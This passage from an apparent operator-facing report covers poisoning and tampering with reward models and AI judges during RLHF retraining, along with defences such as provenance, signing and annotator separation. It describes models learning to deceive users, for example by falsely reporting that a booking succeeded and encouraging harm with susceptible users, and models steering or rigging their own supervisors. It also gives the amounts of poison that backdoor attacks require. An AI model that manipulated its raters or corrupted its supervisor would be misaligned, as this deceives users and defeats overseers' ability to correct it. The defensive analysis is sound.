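An operator can estimate $m$ for any feature it can name. For a brand, it can count the pairs in which only one answer mentions the brand, then check how many of their labels favor the other answer. A brand that appears in only 30 pairs needs far more attention than a feature like answer length. The operator cannot count pairs for a trigger it does not know, so it should assume that no honest pair opposes the poison.

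Even when a trigger is known, it can also be unclear which inputs will activate it. Fu and colleagues marked clean prompts with the years 2022 and 2023 and poisoned prompts with 2024 and 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. The score was 28 for 2026, which did not appear in the training data.

### From the supervisor to the model it trains

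A corrupted reward model does not always corrupt the model that trains against it. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the pairs, or some 2,100, before their chat model acquired the backdoor. That was ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. With 3%, the attack worked if reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice, or if the attacker poisoned only one topic.

The extra stage makes the attack harder because the attacker no longer chooses the answers. A reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the supervised model writes one, and a model that has learned to be harmless rarely does. Developers in this experiment reused the same prompts in both stages, so each poisoned pair also added a triggered prompt to the chat model's training. Using fresh prompts for reinforcement learning would prevent this, and the researchers call the reuse of prompts a crucial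 assumption.

Baumgärtner and colleagues measured how often the supervised model had to produce the desired answer by itself. They had an 11-billion-parameter model write 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, trained it on those answers, and repeated the process three times. The attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of name, opinion and dataset, where success meant that the desired mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of the top-scoring answers. In 10 of the 12 attacks that promoted a favourable opinion, at least 95% of the top-scoring answers contained it.

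The attack worked whenever the supervised model produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. It also nearly always required a reward model that preferred the attacker's answer at least 82.8% of the time. In these experiments, the supervised model was already more likely to produce the mention because the attacker's answers were also in the data for its initial fine-tuning. A clean reward model choosing among the same answers seldom picked the attacker's until they were in the majority. A poisoned supervisor is therefore most dangerous when the supervised model already tends, even slightly, to do what the attacker wants.

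Other experiments produced an effect with less poison than Rando and Tramèr needed. Wu and colleagues trained a chat model against their poisoned reward model to try to make it give one particular answer. The chat model gave that answer less than 1% of the time without poison, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels changed, and 99% with 5%. Producing one answer is a much narrower goal than creating a backdoor that works on every harmful request, and the repeated answers in the dataset made it easier.

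Wang and colleagues found that a modest change in the reward model changed the chat model's behavior. Their poisoned reward model neither favored nor penalized longer answers, yet the chat model trained against it wrote longer answers than the clean chat model for 73.1% of prompts. Its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A separate classifier rated 9.9% of its answers as harmful, up from 7.4%. An operator who checked only the reward model's safety accuracy would have seen a one-point drop.

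The 5% figure is therefore not a general safety margin. It also offers no protection when the supervisor's verdict takes effect directly, because a safety classifier that passes an unsafe answer or a judge that picks the wrong model for release can cause harm without training another model. For those uses, the operator should go by the amount of poisoned data that corrupts the supervisor itself.

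At the hypothetical company, one annotator's 500 pairs are 1.2% of the monthly update, which is more than Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt a reward model but less than they needed to corrupt the chat model. Five annotators working together could supply 2,500 pairs, or 5.9%, which is more than either amount. People who write the quoted web pages could together affect 1,000 pairs, or 2.4%, but even 10% had little effect in Tong and colleagues' web-poisoning test. A single user's 10 pairs are far below any amount in these studies, but they may not be harmless, since the researchers did not test such small amounts on supervisors.

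These comparisons involve some guesswork about how model size matters. Most of the supervisors in these studies had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and all were built on openly available models from 2024 or earlier. Larger models might need more poison or less. Fu and colleagues tested 22 chat models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that size gave no consistent protection. Larger models were more vulnerable in one family and less vulnerable in another. With the same 3% of poison, the average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points across models. The study used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, so its results are only indirect evidence about supervisors.

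### Whether the number or the share matters

An operator needs to know whether collecting more clean data will reduce the effect of poisoned pairs. It will only if the effect depends on their share of the data rather than their number, in which case doubling the clean data doubles the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs.

Most of the experiments above cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more, because the researchers changed the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so both rose together. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments at the reinforcement-learning stage, two passes through data with 3% poison exposed the chat model to more poisoned prompts than one pass through data with 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. They infer that the share matters more than the number. This is a single comparison, and a second pass over the same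 prompts may teach a model less than new prompts would.

Baumgärtner and colleagues' two datasets allow another rough comparison. The smaller dataset had fewer poisoned pairs, but they made up a larger share of the data, and its reward model moved further in the attacker's direction. This suggests that the share of poisoned pairs matters more than their number. However, the clean models started from very different preferences, and the prompts came from different sources.

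Fu and colleagues varied the share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the fitted relation was:

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the mentions and $r$ is the poisoned share of the data. The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.12% with 0.5% poison, and 4.5% with 3%. The effect grows quickly at higher shares, but half a percent does almost nothing. The researchers take the relation as evidence that even a very small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially, but that seems not to hold for this trigger. The trigger was the everyday question, which honest prompts also contain, so an unusual trigger could behave very differently.

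The strongest evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They reported a similar pattern in fine-tuning, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the effect of poison in fine-tuning depended on its share of the data. Neither study poisoned a reward model or a judge, so the question remains open for supervisors.

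Both results could be right, because the effect of dilution may depend on how the developer trains. If training makes one pass through all the data, the model trains on all 212 poisoned pairs, however many clean ones surround them. If training runs for a fixed number of steps and draws pairs at random, the model trains on fewer of the 212 as the dataset grows. Regularisation can matter too. In the simplified reward model, 212 unopposed pairs gave a weight of 3.96. If the developer makes the dataset 12 times larger and applies the penalty to the average loss per pair, the penalty's total strength also grows 12 times and the weight falls to 2.04. Dilution therefore helps in that case, but a 12-fold fall in the poisoned share only roughly halves the weight, and the model still prefers the attacker's feature 88% of the time.

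The two possibilities lead to different estimates for the hypothetical company. The table shows how many poisoned pairs an attacker would need under each, using Rando and Tramèr's result as a reference point.

| Data used to train the judge | Total pairs | Pairs needed if the share matters (0.5%) | Pairs needed if the number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week's new pairs | 10,000 | 50 | 212 |
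| One month's new pairs | 42,500 | 212 | 212 |
| Twelve months of pairs together | 510,000 | 2,550 | 212 |

If an attack's success depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned, small updates are the main danger. An attacker could succeed with about 50 poisoned pairs if a company retrains every week on new pairs alone. The risk is greatest when few people label each batch, because each supplies a large part of it. Wu and colleagues mention a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs from only 70 annotators, where four people could have poisoned nearly 6%. The company could reduce this risk by mixing the new pairs with older ones or by limiting each annotator's share of every batch.

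If the number of bad pairs matters, the main danger is accumulation. An annotator who adds 20 bad pairs a month would attract little attention, but a company that keeps all its data would have 220 of them after 11 months. Mixing in older pairs would only add any bad ones among them. The company would have to track each contributor's total across all the data still in use.

Until someone runs this comparison on supervisors, the company should use the lower of the two estimates for each update. That means 50 pairs for a weekly update on new data, and 212 for a judge trained on the whole year. The company should also limit each contributor's share of the current batch and their total pairs over time.

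## Checking what the supervised model can do to the data

At the hypothetical company, the supervised model wrote the answers in 38,500 of the month's 42,500 pairs and chose none of the labels. This is the least influence it could have. Its influence grows if it can sway the people who label its answers, if its behaviour affects which conversations the company collects, if the AI labeller was trained from the same base model, or if the company lets it run programs that prepare the data.

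All of these can distort an update without the model planning it, and an operator should expect some accidental distortion in every update. Corruption is deliberate only if the model acts as it does because of how that will change its supervisor. This requires a model that can predict how developers will retrain its supervisor and that somehow benefits from the change. The table gives hypothetical examples of accidental distortion and deliberate corruption.

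| How the model affects the data | Without intent | Deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| It writes the answers | The answers become alike, so labels say little about the alternatives | It writes answers that will teach the supervisor a chosen preference |
| It influences the people who label | Training strengthens flattery because people rate it highly | It misleads annotators to change what the supervisor learns |
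| It affects which cases the company collects | Users leave bad conversations without voting | It steers users away from tasks on which it would get bad ratings |
| It shares a base model with the labeller | The labeller favours text that resembles its own | It writes hidden signals that only a related labeller would respond to |
| It runs part of the data pipeline | A script that it wrote drops some pairs by mistake | It removes or relabels pairs that count against it |

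### How ordinary training distorts the next update

A supervisor learns about a habit mainly from pairs in which only one answer shows it. Suppose the supervised model opens a share $p$ of its answers with a compliment, and the two answers in a pair are independent. The share of pairs in which only one answer opens with a compliment is then $2p(1-p)$. If half of the answers open with a compliment, that is 19,250 of the 38,500 pairs. If training has pushed the habit to 99%, it is only about 760, so even annotators who disliked every compliment would have few chances to show it.

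This shortage also makes poisoning easier. If 212 poisoned pairs favoured compliments and 19,250 honest pairs opposed them, a simple reward model would prefer compliments 1% of the time, by the formula for opposing labels. If only 760 honest pairs opposed them, it would prefer compliments 22% of the time.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse the whole loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The supervised model moves first, because its parameters $\theta$ determine which answers people will label. The reward model responds by taking the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that best fit those labels. A small change in $\theta$ therefore affects the expected reward $J$ in two ways:

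$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Here $F$ is the reward after the reward model has responded. The first term is the gain under the current reward model. The second, called the steering term, is the gain or loss from changing the next reward model. Ordinary training follows only the first term.

Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish answers of kind A, which are worth 3, from answers of kind B, which are worth 7. The supervised model writes both equally often, so the reward model minimises its squared error by scoring both 5. Ordinary training then gives the supervised model no reason to prefer B. But if it wrote more B answers, the average label would rise, and so would the next reward model's scores. Ordinary training leaves out this effect. Adding the steering term accounts for it and gives A an effective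 reward of 3 and B an effective reward of 7, which are their true values.

If A also has some superficial feature that the reward model overrates, ordinary training makes the model produce more A answers, which then fill the next update set. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse. The model writes poor answers that get high rewards, and the feedback on them reinforces the reward model's errors. In their tests with small neural networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. They report that adding an approximation of the steering term to training as a penalty prevented collapse in controlled tests and with a 1-billion-parameter language model. Their theory assumes that exactly one setting of the reward model's parameters fits the data best, which is seldom true of large neural networks.

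The same process can help a supervisor. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the training step that raises the model's reward also produces answers that are hard for the current reward model to judge. Retraining the reward model on those answers can correct its mistakes. In both papers, training the model exposes weaknesses in its supervisor. Whether retraining repairs them depends on the labels and on whether the supervisor can represent the correction. Accurate labels on the model's highest-scoring answers are therefore especially useful.

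An operator cannot assume that the distortions will shrink from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it, after the supervised model has adapted to it, would produce the same reward model. Known proofs that repeated retraining leads to a stable reward model assume that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the data. Reinforcement learning can turn a small change in rewards into a large change in behaviour, so those proofs do not apply.

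A supervisor can also become too closely fitted to one model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites work by McKinney and colleagues in which reward functions learned alongside one model sometimes failed to train a new model started from a different random seed. The paper's own repaired reward functions did work for new models, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. So even if the company's April judge works well with the current chatbot, it may not work with the chatbot's replacement.

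### When the old supervisor labels the new data

A developer may let the current supervisor label the new pairs to save annotators' time. The supervised model then writes the answers, the current supervisor chooses between them, and its successor learns from those choices, without any person adding information about which answers are better.

Suppose the old supervisor wrongly gives answer B a 0.6 probability of being the better answer. If the developer draws labels at random with that probability, the successor's loss is lowest when it also predicts 0.6, so it inherits the error unchanged. If the developer always labels the higher-scoring answer as the winner, every copy of this comparison favours B, and training pushes the successor's prediction towards 1, making it more confident in the error than the old supervisor was.

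*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tested a version of this by repeatedly updating the final layer of a reward model with labels derived from the original reward model's scores. The supervised model did only slightly better than with ordinary training, which the researchers attribute mainly to the source of the labels. Their own method, which first recalculates the scores using information from the supervised model, did consistently better. This shows that adding new information helps, but it doesn't show that the supervised model is a safe source of it.

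This practice can also pass on a backdoor after the operator has deleted the poisoned pairs that caused it. If the trigger appears in new prompts, the old supervisor will mislabel the pairs for those prompts, and the successor can learn the backdoor from the labels. To estimate how many ordinary errors are being passed on, the operator can have people label a random sample of the same pairs without seeing the old supervisor's choices. The sample should include pairs on which the old supervisor was confident, because reviewing only its uncertain choices would miss its confident mistakes.

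### When a model gains by changing its supervisor

In the example with answers worth 3 and 7, a model that looked ahead would write better answers because the labels were honest and its effective reward for each answer is the label that answer will receive. If it could persuade annotators to give A answers a 9, it would have an incentive to do so.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied this problem in an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Being a banker earns 10 under the banker reward function, and being a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor",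 the child will ask the mother to get the higher reward, and so chooses the reward function instead of learning it.

A learning process is riggable if the agent can change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. To define this exactly, let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations, $\pi$ a way of choosing actions, and $e(h)$ the average of the reward functions that the process would infer from $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

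$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every $\pi$, both at the start and from any later point. In the example, the sum is the banker reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor reward function if the child asks the father, so the process is riggable.

The consequences can be worse than a biased choice, because the child may also accept a certain loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent acting optimally never accepts such a loss if the process is unriggable.

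They also trained agents in a small grid world, where one agent avoided learning altogether. Both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent had this information, but it treated the two reward functions as equally likely until it asked. It therefore went for the banker's money without asking. It earned 4.9 points by its own calculation but −0.1 by the correct reward function, when 0.9 was available. A supervised model that can keep certain cases from annotators is in a similar position, because the supervisor then has no labels for those cases to learn from.

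An agent can sometimes still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal to making its opponent win. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

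A process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can reveal the right reward function but cannot change it. Formally, the probability of a reward function $R$ after a history $h$ must be

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ is a possible state of the outside world. The history tells the agent which world it is in, and the world determines the reward function. If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they think, asking either parent is uninfluenceable.

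Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Monthly retraining on human feedback is such a process. But a supervised model benefits from rigging it only if the model is rewarded for its supervisor's later verdicts. When each training run rewards the model only for the current supervisor's scores, the run gives it no incentive to change the next supervisor, which is why Gauthier and colleagues found no steering term in ordinary training. The incentive can appear if developers credit a model with rewards that arrive after the supervisor has changed, or if the model has acquired goals that extend beyond the run.

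### Remedies for feedback tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call it feedback tampering when an agent improperly influences how people train or update its reward function. They distinguish tampering from finding answers that a faulty reward function overrates, which does not change the function.

Everitt and colleagues use a test case in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can have this error corrected by visiting the user, or it can change the rewards itself by visiting certain other squares. An ordinary agent that plans optimally changes them so that both objects earn reward, and collects both. They compare four designs that would remove or limit the incentive to tamper.

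| What the agent maximises | What it does in the test case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Today's reward function, while planning for the possibility that people will change it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | It resists correction |
| Today's reward function, as if it would never change | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | It doesn't prepare for likely changes or protect the reward function from accidents |
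| The user's true preferences, inferred from feedback | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | Designers must specify how feedback relates to preferences, and an error can make it dismiss a real correction |
| The reward function that people would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe course of action | Collects diamonds | It must predict events that did not happen, and may ignore a real correction |

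Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the last design with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope during the next hour could write its own reward. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told to maximise the reward the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

The last two designs can still give the agent a reason to seek information by undesirable means, such as forcefully interrogating its user, an example Everitt and colleagues mention. They can also need a great deal of computing power. Most of the guarantees assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. A judge that also decides which models a company releases would break this assumption, because its verdicts would affect the world through those releases too.

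These designs are for idealised agents, and a company cannot just add one to an existing chatbot. The nearest practical equivalent of the last design is to collect some labels on answers from an older, fixed model. The current model cannot influence those labels if the company keeps it away from the annotators and prompts. But because the answers come from the older model, the labels give little protection against the supervisor becoming outdated. The company therefore also needs labels on the current model's answers. If the supervisor learns different things about the same habit from the two sets, that is a reason to investigate.

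### Models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to manipulate the users who rate it without anyone intending this. The experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter chat model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

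In one setting the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip or carried on as if nothing had happened. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted approval for them. The researchers found similar problems with models from another family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

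At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. This happened even when the model was not told that the users were gullible. The researchers compare this to a backdoor that arises without an attacker, in which signs of a susceptible user act as the trigger.

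Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Training often left the model's scores on toxicity and sycophancy benchmarks unchanged, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. The added examples did improve the benchmark scores, which would have made the problem harder to find.

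The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter was acting as a supervisor, and training led the model to behaviour that the filter accepted. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the obvious cases, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that remained.

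The experiments used simulated users and conversations of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated ratings don't represent users in general, but argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of real people give similar ratings. They trained the chat model directly on the votes, so they did not measure how the votes would affect a supervisor. A supervisor retrained on the same votes would presumably learn to approve the false confirmations, since the votes mark them as good answers.

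If 2% of the hypothetical company's 6,500 user votes came from susceptible people, 130 pairs a month could reward manipulation. That is fewer than the 212 pairs in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, but 130 votes that share recognisable features could have more effect than the same number of scattered mistakes. The company's limit of ten votes per account would not help, because these are honest votes from different people.

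The model has less opportunity to target paid annotators in this way. It usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Targeting is easier when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because their messages reveal something about them. General tricks do occur. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid annotators about factual and coding questions. An operator can check for this by giving a sample of pairs to reviewers who have more time, the tool records and the means to verify the answers. If these reviewers overturn many labels that favoured the model, it may be getting rewarded for persuading annotators instead of for good work.

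### Traits that pass through labels and scores

An AI labeller that shares a base model with the supervised model may favour that model's answers because they resemble the labeller's own writing or training data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI judges showed both preferences. The paper's own experiments concern subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's number sequences or code could acquire its traits even after filtering. One proposed explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so a pattern that reflects a trait in one can push the other towards the same trait.

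Magistrali and colleagues asked whether preference labels could have this effect when the student, the model in training, wrote all the text itself. The student and the judge were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The student wrote up to five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers measured how much higher a probability the judge assigned to each sequence when told that it loved a certain animal than when given a neutral instruction. They marked the sequence with the largest increase as the winner and the one with the smallest as the loser. They then trained one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels, and asked both to name their favourite animal.

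With direct preference optimisation, the student with the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the other student did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. If there were no effect, the figure would be about 50%. A second round of training strengthened the effect for all three animals when the students learned by imitating the chosen sequences, but weakened it with direct preference optimisation. The paper's summary mentions only the strengthening.

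The method also let the researchers see small differences in probability that a normal judge's verdict would hide. When they gave the judge the trait only through an instruction and asked it to choose in words between two sequences, the corresponding figures were 0%, 12% and 34%. All three are below 50%, so the trait did not pass in the expected direction. When they also trained the judge to have the trait, the figure was 84% for lions but only 2% for cats.

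Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a standard reinforcement-learning method to test scores instead of labels. Two small student models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. A judge with a favourite animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. To isolate the effect of the animal, they trained each student alongside another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite.

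The researchers planned 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and excluded two because too few of the lists were valid. They established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about 5% of such findings should be false. The effects were small. A transfer score of 0.035, which is within the range of the established results, means that the relative likelihood of the two animal names differed between the students by about 7%. The animal that a student named shifted in only two of the twelve combinations they tested this way, which could be chance given the number of tests.

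There is better evidence that the judge's preference caused the transfer. In two combinations, Kim and Choi gave both students the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared. Transfer also depended on a close relationship between the models. Kim and Choi detected none with judges from the other model family, or in 16 combinations with larger judges, including some from the student's own family. These results do not prove that transfer is absent in such cases, but they favour using a labeller from a different family if an equally accurate one is available.

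Traits more harmful than a favourite animal can also transfer. Twelve further combinations used judges instructed to value rudeness, harshness or persuasiveness. Six showed transfer at the end of training, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. The resulting shift in choices between answers was at most about one percentage point.

Both studies show traits passing from a judge to the model it supervises. Neither trained a judge on a supervised model's answers, so transfer in the opposite direction is an inference. It is most plausible for a judge that learns by imitating text, such as written explanations of verdicts, from a model with the same base, because that resembles the experiments of Cloud and colleagues. It is less plausible for a reward model that learns from pairs of answers that the supervised model wrote, because a trait that marks both answers equally cancels out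 in the comparison. A direct test would take two models that differ in one trait, retrain a separate copy of a judge on each model's answers with human labels, and compare the copies' verdicts on subjects related to the trait.

### Jobs in the data pipeline

A company that uses the supervised model as a coding assistant may let it write the program that removes duplicate pairs or decides which disputed labels a person will review. If the model can edit the merged file, its row in the company's table is wrong, because it can choose labels as well as answers and can alter any of the 42,500 pairs. Even without edit access, the model could determine which labels people correct if it controlled the review queue.

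The company can list every account and tool the model uses and find out which of them can change the prompts, answers, labels, annotator instructions or review queue. For programs the model wrote, someone should compare the data before and after each one runs to see which pairs disappeared. A program that discards 2% of all pairs may be harmless, but it could also be discarding most of the pairs in which annotators marked the model's usual style as worse.

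The list should also cover copies of the model outside the company. An annotator at the labelling firm might paste each task into the company's chatbot and submit its choice. The table would list those labels as human, but the supervised model would have graded its own answers.

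## Recording and controlling where the update data comes from

All three real-world poisoning attacks that NIST (2025) describes targeted systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after less than a day of conversations with Twitter users. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let other malicious emails through. In the third case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, and VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, then misclassified that ransomware. Gmail's filter and VirusTotal did much the same job as a safety classifier, and their attackers relied on the next update to learn from the poisoned data.

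Once an operator has listed the parties that can affect an update set, it can restrict and record what each one does. The record is called provenance if other people can verify where each example came from and who changed it.

### From the contributor to the merged file

Checking contributors' identities stops one person from opening many accounts to get around a limit on what each account can supply. The hypothetical company can afford to check the 60 annotators. The same check would put off many ordinary users, so the company might ask them only for a phone number or a paid subscription, either of which an attacker can buy. Identity checks also leave the company or its supplier holding documents that a thief would want.

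Each contributor can sign what they submit. The annotator's device holds a secret number called a private key. Software combines the key with the prompt, answers and label to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the submission hasn't changed since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends signatures for datasets used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision.

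Signing mainly restricts the labelling firm and anyone who steals its credentials. Without signatures, either could change any of the 30,000 pairs in the monthly delivery. If each annotator signs their own labels, a changed label no longer matches its signature. The company has to issue the keys itself, because otherwise the firm could invent annotators. It should also sign the labelling instructions, since altered instructions would produce thousands of bad labels with valid signatures. The extra work is mostly administrative, because annotators lose keys and change devices. Having the firm sign the whole delivery once is less work, but it protects the file only on its way to the company.

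Files from other sources need a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one label changes. The NSA advises dataset publishers to attach hashes to their raw data, and users to discard any data that fails the check. This blocks attacks through lapsed web domains and takes almost no effort, but it does not remove poison added before the hash was calculated. For the 4,000 pairs from a public dataset, the company could review one copy, store its hash and reuse that copy every month, so that the publisher gets one chance to influence the judge instead of twelve a year. The company would then miss the publisher's honest corrections unless it reviewed each new release.

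Quoted web pages are harder to protect because they change all the time and have no approved original for comparison. The NSA suggests trusting web data only when many sites agree, for instance when the same caption appears with an image on many websites. That won't work for a prompt that quotes a single page. The company can at least store the text as the annotator saw it, so that later edits to the page cannot reach the training data.

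Once the data arrives, an append-only record keeps every change as a new entry and never overwrites an old one. A common way to build such a record is to include the previous entry's hash in the next one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces. Altering entry 10,000 changes its hash and every hash after it. An administrator with full control could recalculate all of them, so the company should send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, every night. The administrator could then rewrite only that day's entries without being caught. An append-only record takes more storage and conflicts with requests to delete personal data. The NSA accepts that operators will sometimes have to delete old material. One solution is to erase the text but keep its hash and a note of the deletion.

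The record reveals tampering, and limits on write access prevent some of it. Annotators need permission to add pairs but not to edit them. The program that merges the sources only needs permission to read the originals and write one new file. Nobody should be able to change the merging program, the instructions or the list of excluded pairs without a second person's approval, and the supervised model should have no write access to any of them, even if it helps with the programming. These limits reduce what a single engineer or a compromised program can do to the 42,500 pairs. They also slow urgent repairs, which tempts staff to share passwords.

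### Tying the trained weights to the data

A clean merged file gives no protection if the training program reads a different one. The company therefore needs a manifest, a signed list of everything that went into the new version: the hashes of the merged file and starting weights, the versions of the training code and software libraries, and the settings. The manifest should also include the hash of the resulting weights and the random numbers used in training, or the seed that generates them. NIST cites an attack that lowered a model's accuracy on chosen classes by changing only the randomness in training.

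NSA adds a rule that the operator must verify the data store's certificate at the start of training and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database. An operator with a deadline may be reluctant to do this, so it is worth deciding beforehand who has the authority to stop a run.

A manifest is most useful after something has gone wrong. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack on a model in use back to the training examples responsible. With good records, the company could then identify the annotator who signed those examples, the annotator's other pairs, and every version of the judge trained on any of them.

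But the manifest is only a statement by whoever ran the training. The dishonest platform that Entezami and Naseh simulated could swap the labels in memory and still report the hash of the customer's original file. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this problem under the name "proof of training data". The trainer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can repeat some of the steps between checkpoints and see whether the results match. Another test relies on the fact that models tend to remember recently seen data better than unseen data.

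For a judge trained on 42,500 pairs, the company could probably afford to repeat the entire run on separate machines and compare the weights. It would have to decide how closely they must match. NIST notes that randomness in machine learning makes verification harder, and two untampered runs on different hardware often end with slightly different weights. If the company accepts small differences, it may also accept the difference made by 212 swapped labels. Fixing the seed, the software and the hardware, and using slower settings that make every calculation repeatable, can give identical weights, and any swap would then show up as a mismatch. The second run must use independently obtained software, or it may repeat the tampering.

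Membership inference estimates whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers developed it to study privacy leaks, but an operator could also use it to test whether a withdrawn example was still used. It is sometimes mistaken for proof that a model was trained only on the recorded data. It cannot show this, because the operator would have to know which extra examples to test.

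### Limiting what one dishonest annotator can do

Provenance shows who supplied an example and who changed it, but not whether the example is honest. A verified annotator can sign a dishonest label with a valid key, and the signed label will pass every check described so far. Similarly, the user votes that rewarded manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments did come from the users they appeared to come from. The NSA likewise notes that content credentials, which are signed information about a media file's origin, cannot establish that the content is true.

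One remedy is to have one annotator write each prompt and another choose the better answer. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, a single annotator did both for each pair. They mention separating the two jobs as a way to make the process more robust, and note that the dataset's creators had not explored this because they got good results with one annotator. Separating the jobs would replace most of an attacker's bad labels with honest ones, which would teach the judge to ignore the trigger. Suppose a malicious annotator writes 500 prompts containing a trigger, and the company assigns each to one of the other 59 annotators at random. If one of them is an accomplice, that person will label about 8 of the prompts, and honest annotators will label the other 492. In the simplified reward model, the judge would then prefer the attacker's answer less than 2% of the time.

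Separation takes extra reading time, because the second annotator has to understand a conversation someone else started. It may also lose information when only the writer knows what they wanted. It cannot apply to the 6,500 user votes, because the user does both jobs, though annotators could relabel a sample. It also does not stop an attacker who relies on honest labels, as in Tong and colleagues' web-poisoning test. NIST says that backdoor attacks of this kind typically need more poisoned examples.

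Assigning tasks to annotators at random matters in its own right, because an accomplice who can pick tasks from a list can look for prompts that contain the trigger and take them. However, some tasks will go to people who know little about the subject, unless the company assigns them at random within groups of qualified annotators.

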